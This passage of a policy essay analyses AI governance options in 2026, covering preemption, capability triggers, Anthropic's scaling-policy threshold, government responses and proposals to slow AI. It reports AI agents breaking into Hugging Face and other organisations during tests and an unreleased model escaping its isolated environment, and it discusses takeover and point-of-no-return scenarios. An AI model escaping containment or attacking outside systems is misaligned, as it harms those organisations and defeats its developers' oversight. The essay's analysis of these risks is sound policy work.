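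Companies reasonably complain that fifty different sets of state rules would be expensive to follow. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take the lead, but they want Congress to decide on federal rules before it overrides the states'. They argue that Congress can preempt a burdensome state law at any time, but would struggle to repeal a broad ban on state laws, or to pass federal rules in their place, given that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

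Henry found the same asymmetry in the Paris forest, and here it favours letting the states continue. The asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because Congress would also struggle to pass a narrow preemption law once a bad state law existed. Winter and Bullock therefore suggest combining the two steps, so that a bill setting federal transparency rules would also preempt the states' transparency rules. They say Congress has always handled new technologies in roughly this order and that the 2025 proposal had no precedent.

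States can also lose their freedom to legislate even if Congress doesn't act. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look for federal funds they could withhold. An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, but a state that fears a lawsuit or the loss of a grant may decide not to pass an AI law.

### Objections to building capacity

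A government that gains the means to regulate AI may be more likely to regulate it unwisely. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously but think elected politicians can supervise regulators. They also point out that reporting duties, testing and hiring don't give an agency the power to ban anything.

That reply exposes a gap in the proposal. An agency that can detect a dangerous model but can't stop its release would still need new powers from Congress to act, and Winter and Bullock's argument about preemption depends on Congress rarely passing anything. They do want flexible legal authorities, and they mention conditional rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. But most of the measures they describe in detail give no power to intervene, which is also why those measures seem to impose so little burden.

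Flexible rules can weaken democratic control. A federal agency can respond faster if it skips public consultation or updates a definition without asking Congress, but either shortcut leaves the public with less say. The Supreme Court has also limited how much rule-making Congress can hand to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance flexibility against democratic control, but they argue that an unprepared government is the greater threat to democracy, because in a crisis it may see no alternative to taking over AI development in secret. Their argument is plausible, though it compares their plan with one of the worst outcomes of doing nothing.

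Their plan also assumes that agencies can keep expert staff from one president to the next. A reader replying to a summary by Bullock (2026) doubted this after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The reader said that the president can now fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, which makes it very hard to build expertise there.

The most serious objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock largely accept this, so they don't recommend wider emergency powers. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government abused wartime powers to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to cut a company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model. Winter and Bullock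 suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would help only if someone independent could test the systems and enforce the rule against the government.

Some people think private organisations could do most of this work. Dean Ball has proposed that government-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market of competing private regulators. Winter and Bullock like both ideas but note that each needs a competent public office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. A group of companies also can't force a rival to follow its standards. Their reply is convincing, but it supports a smaller public office than the rest of their essay does.

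Radical optionality doesn't say when a government should stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock say the government should act if the need becomes clear, but Bullock admits he can't promise everyone will agree on when that has happened. People who disagree about the danger today could support the same preparations and then have the same argument later, with less time to settle it.

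### Where to set a trigger

One way to settle the argument is to agree in advance on a trigger, a measurable condition that obliges someone to act once it occurs. In AI policy, promises to act on a trigger are often called if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without certain safeguards.

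A trigger has to occur early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. If the safeguard takes 18 months to prepare and time horizons double every four months, the trigger has to come four and a half doublings earlier, when the horizon is about 7 hours. The same calculation for other lead times and growth rates gives these trigger levels:

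| Preparation time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 39 hours |
| 18 months | 27 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 36 months | 4.5 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |

Real dangers won't depend on time horizon alone, but the table shows a general difficulty. Every level in the first row is above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, and models have already passed every level in the last row. A government that needs three years to prepare therefore can't use a trigger here and has to start based on a forecast. If groundwork cuts the preparation to 18 months, a trigger becomes useful again at some growth rates. This is a better argument for building capacity than the one about unlimited spending.

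Reporting delays mean the trigger has to be set even earlier. If 16 weeks pass between a measurement and its publication, as happened with METR's review of Anthropic's July models, the 7-hour trigger has to move to just under 4 hours. Earlier triggers also produce more false alarms. A government can reduce the harm from these by attaching less burdensome steps, such as extra reporting, to an early trigger and saving restrictions for a later one.

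The EU AI Act already contains a legal trigger, a presumption that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The threshold is easy to check, and the Commission can change it without a new law, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the finished model can do.

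Companies have tried making commitments that are triggered by AI capabilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended early, rough versions of these commitments because properly researched ones could take decades. He compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases and then improves as it learns. He asked critics to complain less about the lack of rigour and pay more attention to how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve open questions. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, and its own commitments are the best test of his advice.

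### Anthropic's pledge and its new threshold

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. It also promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic first answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later said that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. But it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it originally promised.

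In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). By June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic favoured a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms.

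The new policy consists of published goals, regular risk reports and points at which senior figures can block a major advance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reads it as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time rather than a set of commitments. Under Karnofsky's test, frequent revision is a good sign. But a company will revise its policy often whether it is learning from experience or dropping promises that have become hard to keep, so frequent revision doesn't distinguish the two.

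Kaplan has a point, because a pause by one company does little if others carry on. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and it made the promise anyway. A trigger that binds only one firm becomes harder to honour as the stakes rise, which is a reason to put triggers in laws that apply to every firm.

The policy still has thresholds, including one for the speed of AI research, which has been hard to measure from the start. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* of August 2026, included an updated threshold.

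According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet the updated version in either of two ways. The first is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

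Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. After METR published its wider study in November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

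Others think the acceleration is smaller. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which would explain a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the public test scores were not METR's main evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the rest. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had doubts, some citing the redactions and others Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power.

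More data may not settle this. The threshold of 2 is well inside METR's confidence interval, and the answer also depends on which earlier period counts as normal.

Anthropic then announced that it had met the threshold, though on different grounds. Zinner traces the change through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. In the 2 November version, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current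 ones.

A company that acts on forecasts can respond sooner than one that waits for test scores, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the scores show it. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and its forecasts were among the material it redacted from METR's study.

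It is also unclear what Anthropic now has to do. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans under its policy to record all critical AI development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models, and do more ambitious security research. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. In the filing, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that Anthropic was considering changing the policy to keep humans in control of developing frontier models.

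On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety steps it was taking. A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision, and the promised analysis does not seem to have appeared by the start of December.

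The first public statement that Anthropic had met the threshold therefore came in a document for investors, where misleading statements are illegal under securities law. That supports Winter and Bullock's case for compulsory reporting. But the threshold is a weak trigger, because Anthropic defined it, judges whether it has been met and decides what happens next.

### What governments did after the summer of 2026

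Triggers and better information are useful only if governments respond to warnings, and governments received several in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

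The White House responded in about eleven weeks. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls and a board committee and use an outside auditor. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026), the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the US had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents.

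The FTC does have legal powers. On 30 September, one of its officials confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. An inquiry may also end without a new rule.

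The main state laws were older still. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, had applied since January 2026. New York passed its similar RAISE Act in 2025, to take effect in January 2027. Some duties therefore existed when the incidents happened, which is an argument for having legislated early. But these laws don't show that the incidents prompted any state to act.

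Congress does not appear to have passed a law on frontier AI by the end of November. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing principles for such a law. Zvi's *AI #196*, written for Thanksgiving, mentions senators calling for action, plans for some joint guardrails, and a new national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. The screening policy is a real step against biological weapons, but it does not address AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

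People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic had told investors a serious incident anywhere in the industry could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Winter and Bullock likewise fear that an unprepared government will overreact. So far the American government has done nearly the opposite. That could change after an incident with more obvious victims, since few members of the public noticed any harm from the July incidents.

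A near miss can lead to legislation. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported that an official at the US drug regulator had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market. President Kennedy signed a much stricter drug law 87 days later. Congress could move that quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 and already had a bill.

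Congress also had AI bills available in 2026, including the whistleblower bill and one from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to create a federal testing programme. In April, Winter and Bullock wrote that nobody expected the testing bill to pass. The politics were different from 1962, when Kennedy supported a stronger law. Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI and, according to The Indian Express, rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. More staff, better reports and a finished draft would let a willing government act sooner, but they wouldn't have changed this government's position.

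## How the power to respond can be lost, and whether slowing AI preserves it

A government that refuses to act this year can change its mind, or voters can replace it. Either change helps only if the government can still restrict AI by then, and that ability may not last.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people worried about AI seizing control should plan around the point of no return, when those trying to reduce the danger lose most of their ability to do so, rather than the date of the takeover itself. The point of no return might come years before AI systems hold any visible political power.

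In one of his examples, a company keeps a superhuman AI confined but doesn't know how to make it trustworthy, and rivals will release their own versions before anyone can talk them out of it. The AI might need years to conquer the world, but nobody can stop it any more. Two other examples don't require a superhuman AI. In one, much weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians won't slow them down. In the other, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that nobody listens to warnings.

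Lead times alone can put the point of no return well before the disaster. Suppose a catastrophe will happen in 36 months unless a government prevents it. A new law would work best but takes 30 months, a safety standard takes 12, and an emergency order takes two. To act in time, the government must start the law by month 6, the standard by month 24 or the order by month 34. But if its own ministries run on the AI that the order would switch off by month 20, no minister will sign the order. The standard is then the last option, so the point of no return is month 24, a year before the catastrophe, and the public would notice nothing unusual that month.

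After month 6, the government can no longer make its best response, but it has another year and a half to prevent the catastrophe.

The date also depends on who is acting. Kokotajlo defines it for people who work on AI risk. A legislature can do things they can't, so its date may be later. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may fade over several years, and may have begun to already. If so, no single date is exact, and it is more useful to ask how much a particular group can still change and how quickly its influence is shrinking.

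### Dependence on systems nobody can remove

An organisation can switch off an AI system only if people or other software can take over the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced, and it didn't assign patients at random, so heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

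Losing staff can be worse than losing skill. Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers, each of whom can train two newcomers a year. If it replaces 80 of them with AI and later wants to go back, the remaining 20 can bring it back to 100 during the second year. If it kept only five, that takes until the third year, and if it kept none, it has to find people elsewhere who know the work. Claimants need their money in the meantime, so the office will probably keep using the AI even after finding serious faults in it.

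An organisation can check whether it still works without an AI system by switching the system off for a week. If that isn't safe, it can count the people who could still do the work unaided and estimate how long they would need to train the rest. It can preserve its ability to stop using the system by keeping some of those people and refusing contracts that tie it to one supplier. The extra wages pay for an option that goes unused in most years, which makes them hard to defend in a budget.

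One answer to this worry is that modern societies can't remove electricity either, and few people want to. Dependence is harmful only if the system is unreliable or works against its users, and an office that dislikes one model can often buy another. This answer is good when only one product has the fault, but weaker if all the leading models share it or if people want to take a decision back from AI altogether.

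Political dependence may be harder to reverse than technical dependence, because everyone who profits from AI has a reason to oppose restrictions on it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Many more people now have a financial interest in the company's growth, though that doesn't prove they will oppose safety rules.

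### Lost bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.

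If AI can do all this work, institutions will have much less reason to look after the people who used to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of economic and political power to reinforce each other. Those who profit from AI can use the money to influence elections and public opinion, which makes it harder for people who have lost economic power to win it back through politics.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument. Its name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that governments living on oil revenue neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Personal income taxes and social insurance contributions make up about half of tax revenue in the average rich country. A government that could replace that money with taxes on a few AI companies would depend on those companies rather than on its citizens.

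Some historical evidence supports this. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) found that governments taxed the wealthy most heavily around the mass wars of the twentieth century, when they also conscripted millions of ordinary men. The evidence on oil is more mixed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. If strong institutions protect people from the resource curse, countries need them before the windfall arrives.

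Critics point out that pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. This is a serious objection because it shows political rights can survive without economic usefulness. But pensioners live in societies that still need their children's work, and no country has tested whether those rights would survive if it needed hardly anyone's work. Critics can also reply that people might become much richer even as their share of power falls. That would be a gain, but a person who lives on a government payment has nothing to withhold if the government cuts it.

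Labour's share of national income is the obvious sign to watch, but it isn't enough by itself, because it fell by several percentage points in the US between 2000 and 2016, before large language models existed. A fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages would add to the evidence, as would strikes that no longer cause disruption. In 2026, junior hiring is down but job loss is not widespread, which suggests that people have barely begun to lose power this way.

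Governments could respond by giving every citizen a share in AI companies' profits or by writing a right to income into the constitution. They could in principle do either later, but by then people who had lost their leverage would have to persuade those who had gained it. That is a reason to adopt these measures while employers and governments still need workers.

### Research that outruns oversight

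AI developers could lose control of the pace much sooner, because this route doesn't require most of the economy to change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. METR's estimate of a rough doubling at Anthropic fits that account. As AI does more of the research, staff have less time to examine each change and may approve work they don't understand.

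Amodei also fears a repeat of OpenAI's July incident with more capable agents. He thinks that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his judgement, not the result of a published calculation. But if he is roughly right, almost no law could be put in place in time. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

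A company could measure this loss of oversight by recording what fraction of important research decisions a person has checked and could explain. It could also test whether its monitoring still catches a model that tries to hide something. These measurements would be more useful than research speed alone, since a fast laboratory can still be well supervised.

One way to restore oversight is for developers to wait before using each new model to help build the next. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei, its CEO, suggests that legislation might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

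A fixed wait helps because it slows research more when research is faster. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each generation of models, and AI assistance cuts this to 30.

| Wait between generations | Cycle before | Cycle after | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 30 days | 3 times |
| 14 days | 104 days | 44 days | 2.4 times |
| 90 days | 180 days | 120 days | 1.5 times |

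A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however good its AI became at research. Anthropic's own version, a 14-day wait, would allow up to 26, so it would do little to stop a runaway acceleration. Neither wait limits how large an improvement each generation can be.

Some people think physical limits will preserve human control for longer. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra describes the mines, chip factories, power stations, and robots to run and repair them that AI would need to survive without human labour. Until AI has these, people could in principle stop it by refusing to work. But they would have to know that something was wrong and agree to act together, and they might not manage that if AI was making them rich.

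### The case for triage

Miles Brundage argues in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that it is already too late for a thorough response. Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, wrote in late 2024 that the US needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, which it didn't get. He now hopes to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that an earlier start and slower AI progress would have allowed, but he isn't sure that even this is possible.

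He prioritizes preventing the worst cases, such as a biological weapon that kills billions, an AI takeover, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. He thinks society will probably fail to prevent some lesser disasters, including an unjust economic transition and attacks that kill thousands or millions of people.

Auditing is an example of the choices Brundage has in mind. There aren't enough qualified people to examine hundreds of AI companies for every kind of risk. If governments had created demand for auditors in 2025, there might have been enough by late 2026. Since they didn't, he would concentrate on a few dozen companies at most and a narrow set of dangers. He accepts that the seventieth-best company may soon be dangerous too, but he isn't confident that auditors will cover even the seventh. He runs an organisation that promotes AI auditing, so he has an interest in the conclusion,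 but more money can't quickly fix the shortage he describes.

He also says that governments and companies neglected vaccine purchases, better air disinfection and the repair of open-source software in 2025. Some of these opportunities returned later on a smaller scale. Project Glasswing started searching open-source code for flaws in April 2026, and six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Both would probably have done more good a year earlier, but they were still worth doing. Congress did not pass the federal compromise that Brundage had hoped for before the November elections.

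Triage is risky if transformative AI is twenty years away, because a government that works only on the worst cases will neglect problems it had plenty of time to solve. Talk of lost time can also make people give up. Brundage responds that officials who say Congress is broken, or that nothing happens in an election year, help make this true. The case for his approach is strongest for work that needs people with scarce skills, because an auditor who spends the year on a minor risk can't spend it on a major one. There is less reason to abandon any problem when money is the only constraint.

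### Proposals to slow AI

Slowing AI would delay the catastrophe in the 36-month example, so the government could still start its law. The idea has become much more respectable among the people who build AI. In 2023 Elon Musk and others signed a call for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, but Amodei and Altman did not (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement on slowing AI, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

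Amodei used the same phrase in September for a plan with three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own, and Altman promised to match it.

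He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development of frontier AI. UA.News reports that companies would have to assess risks before each new round of training and before release, and that a regulator could block a dangerous model. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

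OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It would limit how much more intelligent than people AI can become, and require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the thresholds would be based largely on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike METR's tasks, perplexity can still measure progress once models become very capable. But it doesn't measure danger directly, and companies' scores are comparable only if they all test on the same text in the same way.

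Others want to go further. Common Dreams reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, sets out a route to delaying superintelligence. Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

The US government has refused to slow AI. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and the voluntary White House accord covers controls and audits but not the pace of development. The refusal also affects agreements between companies. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Punto Informatico notes that a law may have better chances in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but that Trump can veto it. Congress would need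 two thirds of both houses to override the veto.

### What the companies' pauses have achieved

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. In September it again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting, Altman also raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. In September OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it gave up for safety.

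Anthropic's delay is smaller but better documented. It has postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are moving. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and trains its sensitive models on isolated computers.

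Smaller-scale research continues during the six-week delay, and Amodei admits this will make up for part of it. Six weeks is also less than half the 101 days the US government takes on average to fill a post. The delay may help Anthropic prepare its next model, but it gives hospitals and regulators very little extra time.

### Bostrom's model of the best delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long people should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence stops ageing, they will die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and so live about another 1,400 years on average.

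If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting allows safety research to reduce the danger, but people die of other causes in the meantime. Expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens after t years, are:

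E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the years that follow. The yearly death rates before and after are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The delays that maximise this, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists them, include:

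| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

More danger justifies a longer delay, but faster safety progress can either lengthen or shorten the justified delay. People gain little by waiting if safety work achieves almost nothing, and they don't need to wait long if it works very quickly.

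Suppose the risk of dying from an AI launch is 50%, and each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The first year of delay lowers the risk by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year of delay lowers it by only 1.9 points. Waiting that year loses roughly as much, about 2 points, because the 2.5% who die would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch.

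Bostrom's formula therefore implies that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), however high it was at first. This threshold is 19% if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and about 3% if it halves the risk each year. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so under the model, launching immediately is best even if there is a 50% chance that it kills everyone.

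With 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, since they may not live to see a later one.

Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to change over time. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they fully release it, because they can then study the system itself. If so, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He also considers tests that sometimes reveal danger. With such tests, developers do better to use the results to decide when to launch than to fix a date in advance.

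Bostrom's view seems to contradict that of Amodei, who wants to slow down now, but they may mostly disagree about when studying AI becomes productive. Bostrom thinks the best time is near the end of development, while Amodei thinks today's models are already good enough to learn from. The value of Amodei's extra year or two depends heavily on how quickly that work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If the risk starts at 20%, two years of work would cut it to about 16% if each year removed 10% of the remaining risk, but to 5% if each year removed half.

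The model's largest limitation is that it counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, ordinary deaths become a much weaker reason to hurry, and the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest with a delay of about 38 years, rather than nine, which brings the risk at launch to just under 1%.

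The model also treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half of humanity, though many people would think the two very different. It assumes someone can choose the date, but no one controls it. Bostrom says the results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### If rivals carry on

A leading company can safely delay only while its lead lasts. Bostrom finds this kind of pause attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the lead is only a few months, and that it isn't clear which company has it.

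Amodei gives another reason not to fall behind. He believes Anthropic can move the industry towards safer practices, especially when it leads, but he admits that leading also speeds the industry up. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its caution, and that its safety practices are still far from adequate. If he is right, a careful company that stays ahead may use up the time it hoped to gain.

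*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that on China, Amodei wants tighter controls on advanced chips and stronger protection against theft and copying of American models. Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he asks Amodei whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China are level when dangerous systems are close, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. That would require much more trust than the two countries have now, but less than a permanent ban would.

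Musk expects research to continue whatever companies promise, though they could withhold the results from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model limits misuse by outsiders, but the laboratory can still use it to build the next one. Internal use can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

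### If the benefits come later, or the time goes unused

About 170,000 people die every day, or some seven million in six weeks. AI could have saved only some of them, and a six-week delay in training one model won't necessarily delay a cure by six weeks, because new treatments still have to pass clinical trials. The loss becomes serious if a delay lasts for years or never ends. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent if officials keep finding reasons to wait a little longer.

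He lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects with less oversight. Chips and methods may also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances in one large jump when the pause ends.

Pausing frontier AI development wouldn't stop existing models from spreading, either. Offices would keep replacing caseworkers with the AI they already have, and workers would keep losing bargaining power. Slowing AI is therefore most useful when research is moving faster than oversight. It helps against dependence and lost bargaining power only if people use the time to keep staff, change contracts and pass laws.

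Governments and AI companies may not use the time that slowing AI gives them. Brundage describes 2025 as a year in which governments could have prepared and mostly didn't. The companies have also been slow to let outsiders check what they do with the time. Zvi says the evaluators now working inside the laboratories don't have the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

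A delay is more likely to be useful if the people who ask for it say what they will finish before it ends and what happens if they don't. Anthropic has done some of this by promising to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. But Anthropic itself will judge whether its security is good enough, and by then it may be under pressure from its rivals and shareholders to start training.
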